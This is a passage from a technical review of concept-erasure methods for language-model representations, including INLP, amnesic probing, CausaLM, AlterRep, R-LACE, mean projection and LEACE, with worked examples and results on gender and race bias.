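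The edit also changed the neighbours of individual words. For 40 randomly chosen words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted 43 changes among the 120 nearest neighbours. The neighbours of first names changed more, with the names often moving towards a place or a famous person's surname. The nearest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" from "anna" to "hagia".

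### Erasure inside a classifier

Many neural networks for classification consist of an encoder and a linear last layer, which turns the encoder's vector into a prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues train the whole network for its main task, freeze the encoder and run INLP on its vectors. They then place the projection between the two parts and retrain only the last layer:

```
text ──► encoder ──► vector ──► projection P ──► last layer ──► prediction
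         (frozen)                                (retrained)
```

The last layer needs retraining because it may have relied on information that the projection removed. Retraining can't restore the deleted directions, since many different vectors have the same projection. Ravfogel and Elazar describe INLP as a special case of adversarial removal, in which the adversary must be linear and a fixed projection replaces joint training, which is often unstable.

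Ravfogel and colleagues call the resulting classifier "oblivious" to the attribute. For Nancy Lee's biography, they are claiming that the classifier does not use any gender information that a linear classifier could read from the vectors. Swapping the pronouns could still change the prediction. Suppose the swap moves the biography's vector by (1, 1) and INLP has deleted only the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection removes (0.84, 1.12) of this movement, but the remaining (0.16, −0.12) still reaches the last layer and could change the prediction. The 2020 experiments measured accuracy and TPR gaps, not the effect of such swaps.

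An attribute can also be hidden across a whole dataset but readable within one profession. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, and the four groups are equally large. This number does not predict gender across the whole dataset, but it predicts gender perfectly among nurses. Such a leak can affect the TPR gap, which compares men and women within a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used a variant of INLP for their classifiers. In each round, they picked a random class of the main task, such as one profession, and trained the gender classifier only on people in that class.

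### Tweets with a growing racial imbalance

They first tested this variant on the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used, with sentiment as the main task and the variety of English (African-American or Standard American) as a stand-in for race. They encoded the tweets with DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, followed by a small network with one hidden layer. Each version of the data had equal numbers of positive and negative tweets and equal numbers of tweets in each variety of English, but the proportions of the two varieties within each sentiment class differed between versions. In the most unbalanced version, African-American English made up 80% of positive tweets and 20% of negative ones.

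| African-American English among positive tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Without INLP, both the gap and accuracy grew with the imbalance. INLP reduced the gap every time, but it also greatly reduced accuracy in the two most unbalanced versions. Some loss was to be expected, because with an 80% imbalance, guessing sentiment from race alone would be right 80% of the time. But accuracy fell to 67%, below the 75% that the edited classifier reached on balanced data. This suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment.

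The loss of accuracy depends on the number of rounds. In the 80% version, accuracy hardly fell during the first 180 rounds, while the gap shrank greatly. After that, both fell more sharply. Ravfogel and colleagues admit that their stopping point was somewhat arbitrary, and suggest that users decide how much accuracy they are willing to give up.

### Biographies

The most realistic test used 393,423 biographies from Bias in Bios, with names and pronouns left in. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted professions from word counts, summed FastText word embeddings, and frozen CLS vectors from BERT. They ran 100 rounds of projection on the word counts, 150 on the FastText embeddings and 300 on the BERT vectors.

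| Measure | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy | 78.2% → 80.1% | 78.1% → 73.0% | 80.9% → 75.2% |
| TPR gap (root mean square) | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| Correlation of the gap with the share of women | 0.894 → 0.670 | 0.896 → 0.425 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With BERT, INLP nearly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by about 5.7 percentage points. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report a similar trade-off for INLP, with 74.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.065. For word counts, they report 77.1% accuracy, so the small gain in the original experiment may not be reliable.

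The last row of the table gives the correlation between the gap and the gender make-up of each profession. A high correlation means that the classifier is better at recognising people of whichever gender is more common in a profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.71 with word embeddings after deleting names and pronouns from the text. INLP reduced it to 0.425 without deleting any words. With BERT, the correlation after INLP was 0.470, so the classifier still favoured the majority gender to some extent.

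Ravfogel and colleagues also examined which words the edit affected. In the word-count version, the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, but those of "specializes", "practices" and "medicine" also ranked high. In the FastText version, the first deleted direction separated male from female pronouns. A later one had "preschool" and "caregivers" at its female end, and another had the years 1935 and 1955 at its male end. The researchers could not tell whether such patterns were accidents of the data or real differences between men's and women's biographies. Words like "medicine" also help to identify a profession, and later research has examined why erasing an attribute correlated with the main task harms performance on that task.

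### Limits that the authors stated

INLP hides an attribute only from linear classifiers, so Ravfogel and colleagues warn users not to put non-linear layers after the projection. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) tries to address this limitation by adding non-linear features to the vectors before running INLP, so that INLP's linear classifiers can also detect non-linear patterns.

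The method also assumes a large training sample that resembles the data the classifier will process. If the sample is unrepresentative, decisions may remain biased. Even with good data, removing linear information does not guarantee equal true positive rates or demographic parity. Ravfogel and colleagues found that it tends to reduce the gap in true positive rates, but they leave it to users to check the result.

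Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues released the edited GloVe vectors and the BERT projection on their code page, *nullspace projection*. The BERT projection was fitted to the biographies, applies only to the CLS vector at layer 12, and requires a retrained last layer. The researchers urge users not to treat the results as "gender-neutral embeddings", because they relied on one fairly simple definition of gender association and tested it on only a few benchmarks.

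## 2020 and 2021: using erasure to measure what a model relies on

Erasure can also test whether a model relies on some property of a text. Deleting the property from the model's vectors should change the output if the model relies on that property, and have no effect otherwise. In 2020 researchers began using INLP and adversarial training this way, more to explain language models than to make their decisions fairer. They erase a property, run the rest of the model, and treat the change in output as a measure of the property's importance.

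If h(x) is the vector for a text x, h¬Z(x) is the same vector after the erasure of a property Z, and c is the rest of the model, the experiment compares

c(h(x)) with c(h¬Z(x))

Unlike a probe, this comparison tests whether c uses Z.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Amnesic Probing* and tested it on BERT-base, mainly on BERT's own task of predicting the word at each position. They ran INLP on the last layer's vectors until a new linear classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's unchanged word-prediction layer. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any edit.

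They erased six properties, one at a time. The first two were part-of-speech labels, one a coarse set of 12, such as noun and verb, and the other a finer set of 45. The third was the dependency label, which has 41 values and gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The fourth was the named-entity label, which shows whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or other entity. The last two were whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one.

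A fall in accuracy proves little on its own, because any edit may damage the vectors. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls:

- **Random directions.** They deleted as many directions as INLP had, but chose them at random. If this does as much harm as erasing the property, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.
- **Selectivity.** They attached 32 extra numbers to each edited vector to encode the correct label, and trained the word-prediction layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, INLP has removed something else as well.

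| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasure | Random directions | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
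| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09% | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by less than 5. Giving the label back raised accuracy above the original 94.12%. It exceeded the original because the extra training helps by itself: when Elazar and colleagues gave labels to unedited vectors and trained in the same way, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points.

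The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret. With 41 labels, each round of INLP can delete 41 directions, so 18 rounds deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Very little information can remain in the other 30, whichever directions are deleted. Random deletion accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost, and giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.78%. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but they acknowledge that INLP must have removed unrelated features too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, using methods that delete only one direction per label, and accuracy in the random control stayed near 94%.

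The results for phrase boundaries show why a probe is a poor guide to what a model uses. A probe recognised phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing this information did not hurt word prediction and barely changed the probabilities that BERT gave to other words. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation, so the phrase-boundary results are better evidence.

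### Which words suffer, and at which layer

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. BERT predicted 57% of the hidden words correctly before any deletion. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy to 33%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 55%. The experiment failed for dependency labels because INLP deleted 820 directions over its rounds, which is more than the number of dimensions in the vectors. Accuracy fell to 4.67% both with INLP and with random directions.

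Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more for some kinds of word than for others. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, predicting "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. This pattern is more informative than the average score, because a model that has lost part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake.

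They also erased properties at earlier layers and let the remaining layers process the edited vectors. When they left the words visible and erased coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered it, with accuracies only 6 to 13 points below normal. Later layers can apparently rebuild the property from what INLP leaves. An attribute hidden at one layer may therefore become readable again at a later one.

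A probe could read coarse part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but this did not show where the information mattered most. Erasing it did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. Phrase boundaries did have some influence in the middle layers when the words were hidden. Erasing them at the last layer therefore shows only that BERT no longer relies on them there, since it may have already used them in earlier layers.

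### Erasure as ablation

Neuroscientists learn what a brain region does by studying what goes wrong after damage to it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat concept erasure as an experiment of the same kind, which researchers on neural networks call an ablation. Their theory states when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated network. Roughly, each intervention on the network must correspond to an intervention on the simple model, and the results must match. For erasure, the simple model has three variables:

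```
text X ────► output Y ◄──── erased? Z
```

Z is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when the experimenter has erased the concept. Y is the output the network should produce. This is its usual output, except when Z = 1 and the concept should matter for the input. In that case, Y is a degraded output that the experimenter has specified in advance. For example, erasing "dog" from a network that captions pictures should worsen its captions for pictures of dogs and leave its other captions unchanged. The erasure succeeds if the network's output matches Y.

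The diagram contains no variable for the concept itself, so an experimenter can switch part of speech off but cannot set it to "verb". Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablations can test whether a model uses a concept but do not characterise how.

The effect of erasing gender differs from the effect of gender in the same way. Suppose a classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.6 for Nancy Lee's biography and 0.4 for a version about a man, and that erasing gender produces a probability of 0.5. Erasure then changes the output by 0.1, although gender changes it by 0.2. The probability after erasure also need not fall between the other two. The edited vector may not resemble that of any real biography, and the classifier may give "nurse" a probability of 0.2 or 0.9.

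An amnesic probe measures how much a model relies on a property only if the edit removes everything about the property that the model can use, and nothing else that it needs. The experiment may understate the model's reliance if non-linear traces remain, or overstate it if INLP also deletes correlated information. Later work has found effects even for properties that a model does not use at all. Elazar and colleagues warn that their classifiers may pick up any feature that correlates with the labels, and urge caution about causal interpretations. They also decline to rank the properties by importance, since INLP deleted a different number of directions for each.

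### CausaLM: forgetting one concept while remembering another

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) designed *CausaLM* to erase one concept while protecting information correlated with it. They imagine measuring how much a classifier relies on adjectives when it judges whether a news article is positive or negative. A writer who dislikes a politician will choose harsher adjectives when writing about that person, so the adjectives in an article are correlated with the politician it covers. Comparing articles with many positive adjectives to articles with few would therefore mix the influence of the adjectives with that of the politician, and erasing the adjectives might also erase information about the politician.

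CausaLM therefore begins with a causal graph, which the researcher draws, of the concepts that shape the text. The *treated concept* is the one whose effect the researcher wants to know. The *control concepts* are those that might be confused with it. Feder and colleagues then continue BERT's training with its two original exercises and two new ones, to minimise

L_words + L_order + L_control − λ L_treated

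The first two losses train BERT to predict hidden words and the order of passages. The third trains it to keep the control concept predictable from its representations. The fourth uses a gradient-reversal layer to make the treated concept hard to predict from them. All this training happens before a classifier is trained for the main task, so the adversarial loss does not compete directly with the loss for that task.

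The result is a second BERT, which should represent texts as if the treated concept did not exist. Feder and colleagues train one classifier on the original BERT's vectors and another on the second BERT's, and give both the same test texts. If p_k(x) is the first classifier's probability for class k and p′_k(x) is the second's, their estimate of the concept's effect over n texts is

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k |p_k(x_i) − p′_k(x_i)|

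For example, if one classifier gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the other gives them (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the text contributes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The largest possible value is 2. The formula ignores signs, so the estimate measures how far the predictions move but not in which direction. Shifts in opposite directions therefore do not cancel, whereas they would in Pearl's average causal effect.

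To check such estimates against a known true effect, Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, each about a named person in some mood, such as joy or fear. The main task was to predict the mood. Every sentence had one partner that differed only in gender and another that differed only in race, which was indicated by the name. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the first partner was about Dan and the second about Nia. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, the change in the original classifier's probabilities between partners is the true effect of the changed words.

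They also varied how strongly the training data linked the attribute to the mood. In the balanced version, they chose names at random. For gender, 90% of the joyful sentences and half of the others had women's names in the gentle version. In the aggressive version, 90% of the joyful sentences and 10% of the others had women's names.

| Attribute | Version | Paired texts (true effect) | CausaLM | Comparing groups | INLP |
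|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.039, which is good for large effects but less so for small ones. In the balanced data, its estimate for race was more than three times the true effect. From the balanced to the gentle version, the estimate fell while the true effect nearly doubled. Comparing the two groups' average predictions, without any intervention, overestimated some effects and underestimated others.

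INLP's estimates were far too high throughout. On the balanced data, erasing race changed the predictions about 42 times as much as changing the person's race did, so a large change after erasure did not show that the classifier had relied on race. Feder and colleagues ran INLP with its default settings and suggest that it overestimated the effects because it does nothing to preserve the control concepts.

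The TPR gap did not track the true effect of gender either. Summed over the moods, it was 0.003 in both the balanced and the aggressive version, although the true effect was more than twice as large in the aggressive one. For race, the gap did grow with the effect, from 0.002 to 0.049. The TPR gap depends only on a classifier's mistakes, and its probabilities can shift a good deal without it making more of them.

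The second BERT also helped reduce bias. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on balanced data, where relying on gender or race no longer helps. Accuracy rose from 92.4% with the original BERT to 97.1% with the second in the gender experiment, and from 92.2% to 97.0% in the race experiment.

### What CausaLM has to assume

CausaLM depends on the causal graph. Feder and colleagues assume that the treated concept can change while every other concept stays the same. In their example of medical notes, a patient's depression leads the doctor to suggest a treatment. If the suggestion follows entirely from the depression, neither could realistically change without the other. Even when the assumption holds, the estimate depends on which control concepts the researcher chooses. In an experiment on the topics of film reviews, adding a second control topic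 lowered one estimate from 0.207 to 0.190.

Classifiers could predict gender from the second BERT's vectors only slightly better than chance, and accuracy on the control concepts was 2 to 10 points lower than with the original BERT. The second BERT therefore kept most of the information about the chosen controls, but these tests can't reveal a confounded concept that nobody thought of.

Feder and colleagues also acknowledge that CausaLM compares vectors that encode a concept with vectors that do not, whereas the paired texts compare women with men. For adjectives, the two comparisons correspond because a review can be written without adjectives, and the estimate was 0.385 against a measured effect of 0.397. It is harder to write a sentence about a person of no gender. The close results for gender are therefore an empirical finding on simple, synthetic sentences, and the definition of the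 estimate does not guarantee them for other text.

### Moving a vector across the boundary

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can change its value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, with a method called AlterRep. They studied sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". The words "the officers love" form a relative clause, which describes the skater. The verb "is" falls outside this clause, so it must agree with "skater". If BERT wrongly represented the verb as inside the clause, it should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because "are" agrees with "officers".

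This gives a prediction about the direction of the change, which erasure could not test. Moving the verb's vector towards those of words inside relative clauses should make the wrong verb form more likely, and moving it away from them should make the right form more likely.

AlterRep starts with eight rounds of INLP, which find eight directions w that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside it. Each w has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. A vector h is then the sum of its components along these directions and a remainder h_N, which is all that INLP would leave. Instead of discarding the components, AlterRep gives them all the same sign and scales them by a factor α:

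h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w   (inside the clause)

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w   (outside the clause)

In the earlier projection example, w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so w·h = 2 and INLP leaves h_N = (0.8, −0.6). With α = 1, h⁻ is (0.8, −0.6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2). This is the mirror image of h across the classifier's boundary, with w·h⁻ = −2. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which pushes the vector four times as far past the boundary.

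They tried to keep the directions from encoding whether a word was singular or plural. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense and had the same form in the singular and plural. They also paired sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" with "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that the same words appeared both inside and outside a relative clause.

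For the test, they hid the main verb, changed its vector at one layer, and let the remaining layers of BERT run as usual. They measured the probability of error, which is the probability of the wrong form divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are". Before the change, it averaged 8% for sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

In BERT-base, moving the vector inside the clause raised the probability of error by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Moving it further outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, which was within the margin of error. BERT had little room to improve, but on the sentences where it had originally preferred the wrong form, the same change lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points.

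The controls make it unlikely that general damage to the vectors caused these changes. The probability of error did not change significantly when both nouns were singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Changing the vectors along random directions produced only small shifts that did not fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also had the predicted effect on other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT represents the different types in a partly shared way.

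As in amnesic probing, BERT did not always use the information that a probe could read from its vectors. A probe could tell at every layer, with over 90% accuracy, whether a word was inside a relative clause, but only changes in the middle layers affected the verb as predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the negative results with caution, because the later, non-linear layers may transform the edited vectors in ways that a linear method cannot account for. When the change was large (α = 8), errors rose somewhat even in sentences that it should not have affected, perhaps because the vectors no longer resembled any that BERT normally produces.

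### Which quantity, under which assumption

*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, argues that every such method rests on assumptions that researchers should disclose. Here each method estimates a different quantity, and needs a different assumption before that quantity counts as the causal effect of a concept:

| Method | What it estimates | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
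| Amnesic probing | The fall in accuracy when a projection deletes a property from one layer's vectors and the rest of the model stays the same | The projection deletes all that the model can use of the property, and nothing else that it needs |
| CausaLM | The average movement of class probabilities between a classifier on the original BERT and one on a BERT trained to forget the concept | The concept can change by itself, and the control tasks preserve every concept confounded with it |
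| AlterRep | The change in the probability of error when a vector moves across the boundary and the rest of the model stays the same | The directions encode only the chosen property, and later layers treat the new vector like a natural one |
| Paired texts | The movement of class probabilities when the words that signal an attribute change and the rest of the text stays the same | The changed words signal the attribute and nothing else |

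None of the four methods measures the total effect of gender because, like the pronoun swap, they would all leave Nancy Lee's career unchanged. Later benchmarks use paired texts to test how well erasure and its alternatives estimate the effect of the words that signal an attribute.

In activation patching, another common technique, a researcher runs the model on a second real text, such as a man's biography, and copies part of the resulting vector into the run on Lee's. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, patching tests whether the information in that part is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while amnesic probing tests what happens when the information is erased. *Position* lists assumptions behind patching, including that the patched components carry the whole effect and that the patch does not activate other parts of the network that would normally be inactive.

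## 2022 and 2023: the smallest linear edit that hides an attribute

INLP can hide an attribute from linear classifiers, but it may delete hundreds of directions from BERT's vectors to do so. In 2022 and 2023 researchers looked for the smallest edit that hides an attribute just as well. For an attribute with two values, deleting the right single direction is enough.

### Why INLP deletes too much

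Suppose four biographies each have a vector of two numbers. The women's are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the men's are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second number minus the first is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so a classifier with weights (−1, 1) separates them perfectly, with the widest margin of any linear classifier. INLP therefore deletes the direction (−1, 1). This leaves (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) for the women, and (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) for the men. A new classifier that predicts "woman" when the numbers exceed 1 still classifies three of the four people correctly. A second round of INLP deletes the only direction left, which reduces every vector to zero.

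Deleting the direction (0, 1) would have been better, because it removes gender in one step and leaves the first number unchanged. It sets the second number to zero, so the women and the men both have (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

INLP misses this direction because a classifier's weights do not show where the gender information lies. The first number in these vectors is unrelated to gender, since one woman and one man have 1 and the others have −1. The classifier still uses it, because subtracting it cancels the variation in the second number that is unrelated to gender.

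Ravfogel and colleagues proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that the same thing happens in linear regression. Let X be a table with one vector per row and y the list of attribute values, both measured from their averages. The best regression weights, which INLP would delete first, are

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The best direction to delete is

Xᵀy

This is the covariance direction, which records how strongly each number in the vector rises and falls with the attribute. Once this direction is removed, no linear regression can do better than always predicting the average of y. The two directions usually differ when the numbers in a vector are correlated with one another. In the example, they are (−1, 1) and (0, 1).

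In the same work, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP finds the best directions when the aim is to remove as much covariance as possible. For classification there is no such proof and no formula for the best direction, so they developed a method that searches for it.

### R-LACE: a predictor against a projection

The method is called R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure. It trains two components on the same fixed vectors. One is a linear predictor with weights θ, and the other is a projection P that deletes k directions. With ℓ for the loss on each example, the training objective is

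min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Training adjusts the predictor's weights θ to predict the attribute better and the projection P to make those predictions worse. This resembles the adversarial training of 2018, but it trains a projection instead of the encoder. BERT does not change, and P does limited harm because it can only delete k directions. The researcher sets k in advance, ideally to the smallest value that reduces the predictor to chance accuracy.

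Such a game is much easier to solve if any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Projections do not have this property. One projection might keep the first number of a vector and delete the second, while another does the opposite. Their average halves both numbers, so it is not a projection. R-LACE therefore relaxes the problem by allowing all mixtures of the permitted projections, which form a set called the Fantope. If the vectors have D numbers, a matrix in this set multiplies a vector's component along each of D perpendicular directions by a factor between 0 and 1, and the factors must add up to D − k. In a projection, every factor is either 0 or 1.

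R-LACE then repeats three steps:

1. Hold P fixed and change θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and change P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

In the last step, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every factor, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. It picks the amount that gives the right total. For example, with vectors of three numbers and k = 1, the factors must add up to 2. If they are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4, subtracting 0.15 gives 1.15, 0.75 and 0.25, and lowering the first to 1 makes the total 2. When training ends, R-LACE turns P into a true projection by deleting the k directions with the smallest factors and keeping the others in full. In a check on word embeddings with k = 6, the factors were already close to 0 or 1, so this rounding changed little.

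Alternating updates may still circle around the solution without reaching it. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the loss fluctuate in their experiments, so they tested P against newly trained classifiers during training. In the word-embedding experiment, they froze P after every 1,000 batches, trained a new classifier until it stopped improving, and recorded its loss. They kept the version of P that gave the highest loss. This avoids choosing a P whose loss is high only because the classifier trained alongside it has not yet adapted to the latest changes in the representation.

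On the GloVe embeddings from the INLP experiments, R-LACE reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to almost 50% by deleting one direction. INLP had not reduced accuracy to chance after deleting 20 directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method did not significantly affect the classifier with one to ten directions.

These results showed that one deletion can stop linear classifiers from predicting gender, even though many directions can predict it. This changed the interpretation of INLP's many rounds, which Ravfogel and colleagues had explained in 2020 by the many directions that can each partly capture an attribute. Non-linear classifiers still recovered gender from the edited embeddings with over 90% accuracy, a problem that later methods address directly.

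Ravfogel and colleagues ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of face photographs to prevent a linear classifier from detecting whether a person wore glasses. The edit drew something like sunglasses on every face, and the classifier failed because everyone now appeared to wear glasses. Similarly, hiding gender in a text vector may not make the vector represent a person of unspecified gender.

### One direction in BERT

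Ravfogel and colleagues then tested R-LACE on the CLS vectors of the biographies in Bias in Bios. They first compressed the vectors from 768 to 300 numbers, keeping the directions of greatest variation. After each edit, they retrained the profession classifier. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time.

| BERT | Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
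|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| Frozen | R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| Frozen | INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| Frozen | INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 96.89% | 85.12% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.59% | 85.09% | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned | INLP, 100 directions | 53.04% | 84.98% | 0.113 |
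| Fine-tuned against a linear adversary | None | 99.23% | 84.92% | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuned against a non-linear adversary | None | 99.57% | 84.87% | 0.128 |

With frozen BERT, R-LACE hid gender while lowering profession accuracy by only 0.28 points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions, a third of those available, and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. When R-LACE also removed 100 directions, profession accuracy was still 77.28%, so the number of directions does not explain all of the difference. INLP's TPR gap was only slightly smaller than R-LACE's.

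In the fine-tuned model, hiding gender reduced the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117, a change smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs (0.011). Profession accuracy barely changed either, which suggests that the last layer made little use of the deleted direction, even though a probe could predict gender from the unedited vectors with almost 97% accuracy. Gender may have already affected how the earlier layers encoded professions, which an edit at the end could not undo.

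Adversarial training neither hid gender nor shrank the TPR gap. The adversary's accuracy always fell below 55% during training, which researchers often take as a sign of success. But a new classifier then recovered gender with over 99% accuracy, higher than for the model fine-tuned without an adversary. Elazar and Goldberg had seen the same failure in recurrent networks, though their new classifiers scored only a few points above chance. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between readable gender and the TPR gap is not clear-cut. Their table includes a pair of models with nearly equal gaps, even though gender was almost perfectly readable in one and hidden in the other.

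### Mean projection and SAL

Other researchers found suitable directions without playing a game. In *mean projection*, Haghighatkhah and colleagues average the vectors of each group and delete the direction from one average to the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

In the four-biography example, the women's average is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1). Their difference is (0, 2), so mean projection deletes the second number. For any attribute with two values, the difference between the averages points along the covariance direction, so mean projection gives the same answer as Ravfogel and colleagues' formula for regression.

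Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the GloVe experiment with three classes of words. Mean projection removed only two directions to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.1%, close to the chance level of about 33%. INLP took 12 rounds to reach about the same accuracy. Mean projection also changed the rest of the space less, with 8 changes among the neighbours of random words compared with 43 for INLP.

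For each of the 28 professions, they computed one direction from the average BERT vectors of its male and female biographies. The edited vectors gave a profession accuracy of 75.2% and a TPR gap of 0.083, close to the 74.7% and 0.065 they reported for INLP, which used more than ten times as many projections.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced a closely related method based on covariance, called spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the covariance between each number in the vector and each number that encodes the attribute. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to rank directions by how strongly they vary with the attribute. SAL deletes the top-ranked directions, although the same technique is often used to keep them.

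On GloVe, deleting the top direction left the accuracy of a linear gender classifier at 100%, and deleting the second as well reduced it to 50.2%. Since the difference between two averages is a single direction, the top direction probably captured something other than gender. Correlations with human judgements of word similarity stayed the same or rose by 0.01 to 0.02, whereas INLP raised them much more.

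### When no linear classifier can succeed

Mean projection and SAL worked in experiments, but neither came with a proof that it would always hide the attribute. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues supplied one by proving that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The vectors linearly guard the attribute.
- Every group has the same mean vector.
- Every number in the vector has zero covariance with the attribute.

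The proof uses convex losses. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the separate predictions. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex, and so is the loss of an SVM.

If women and men have the same mean vector, no linear predictor of gender can beat the best constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss on the women is at least as large as the loss of its average prediction for them. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction for the women's mean vector. The same reasoning applies to the men, and since their mean vector is the same, so is their average prediction. Giving everyone this one prediction would therefore lead to a loss no greater than the predictor's own.

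If the means differ, a linear classifier that starts from a constant guess can lower its cross-entropy by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ. A constant guess is therefore the best linear prediction only if the means are equal.

The link with covariance is a short calculation. If Zⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | Zⱼ = 1] − E[Xᵢ])

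For example, if 40% of the people are women, and one number in the vector averages 0.5 for women and 0.2 for everyone, the covariance is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.12. It is zero only if the women's average equals the overall average.

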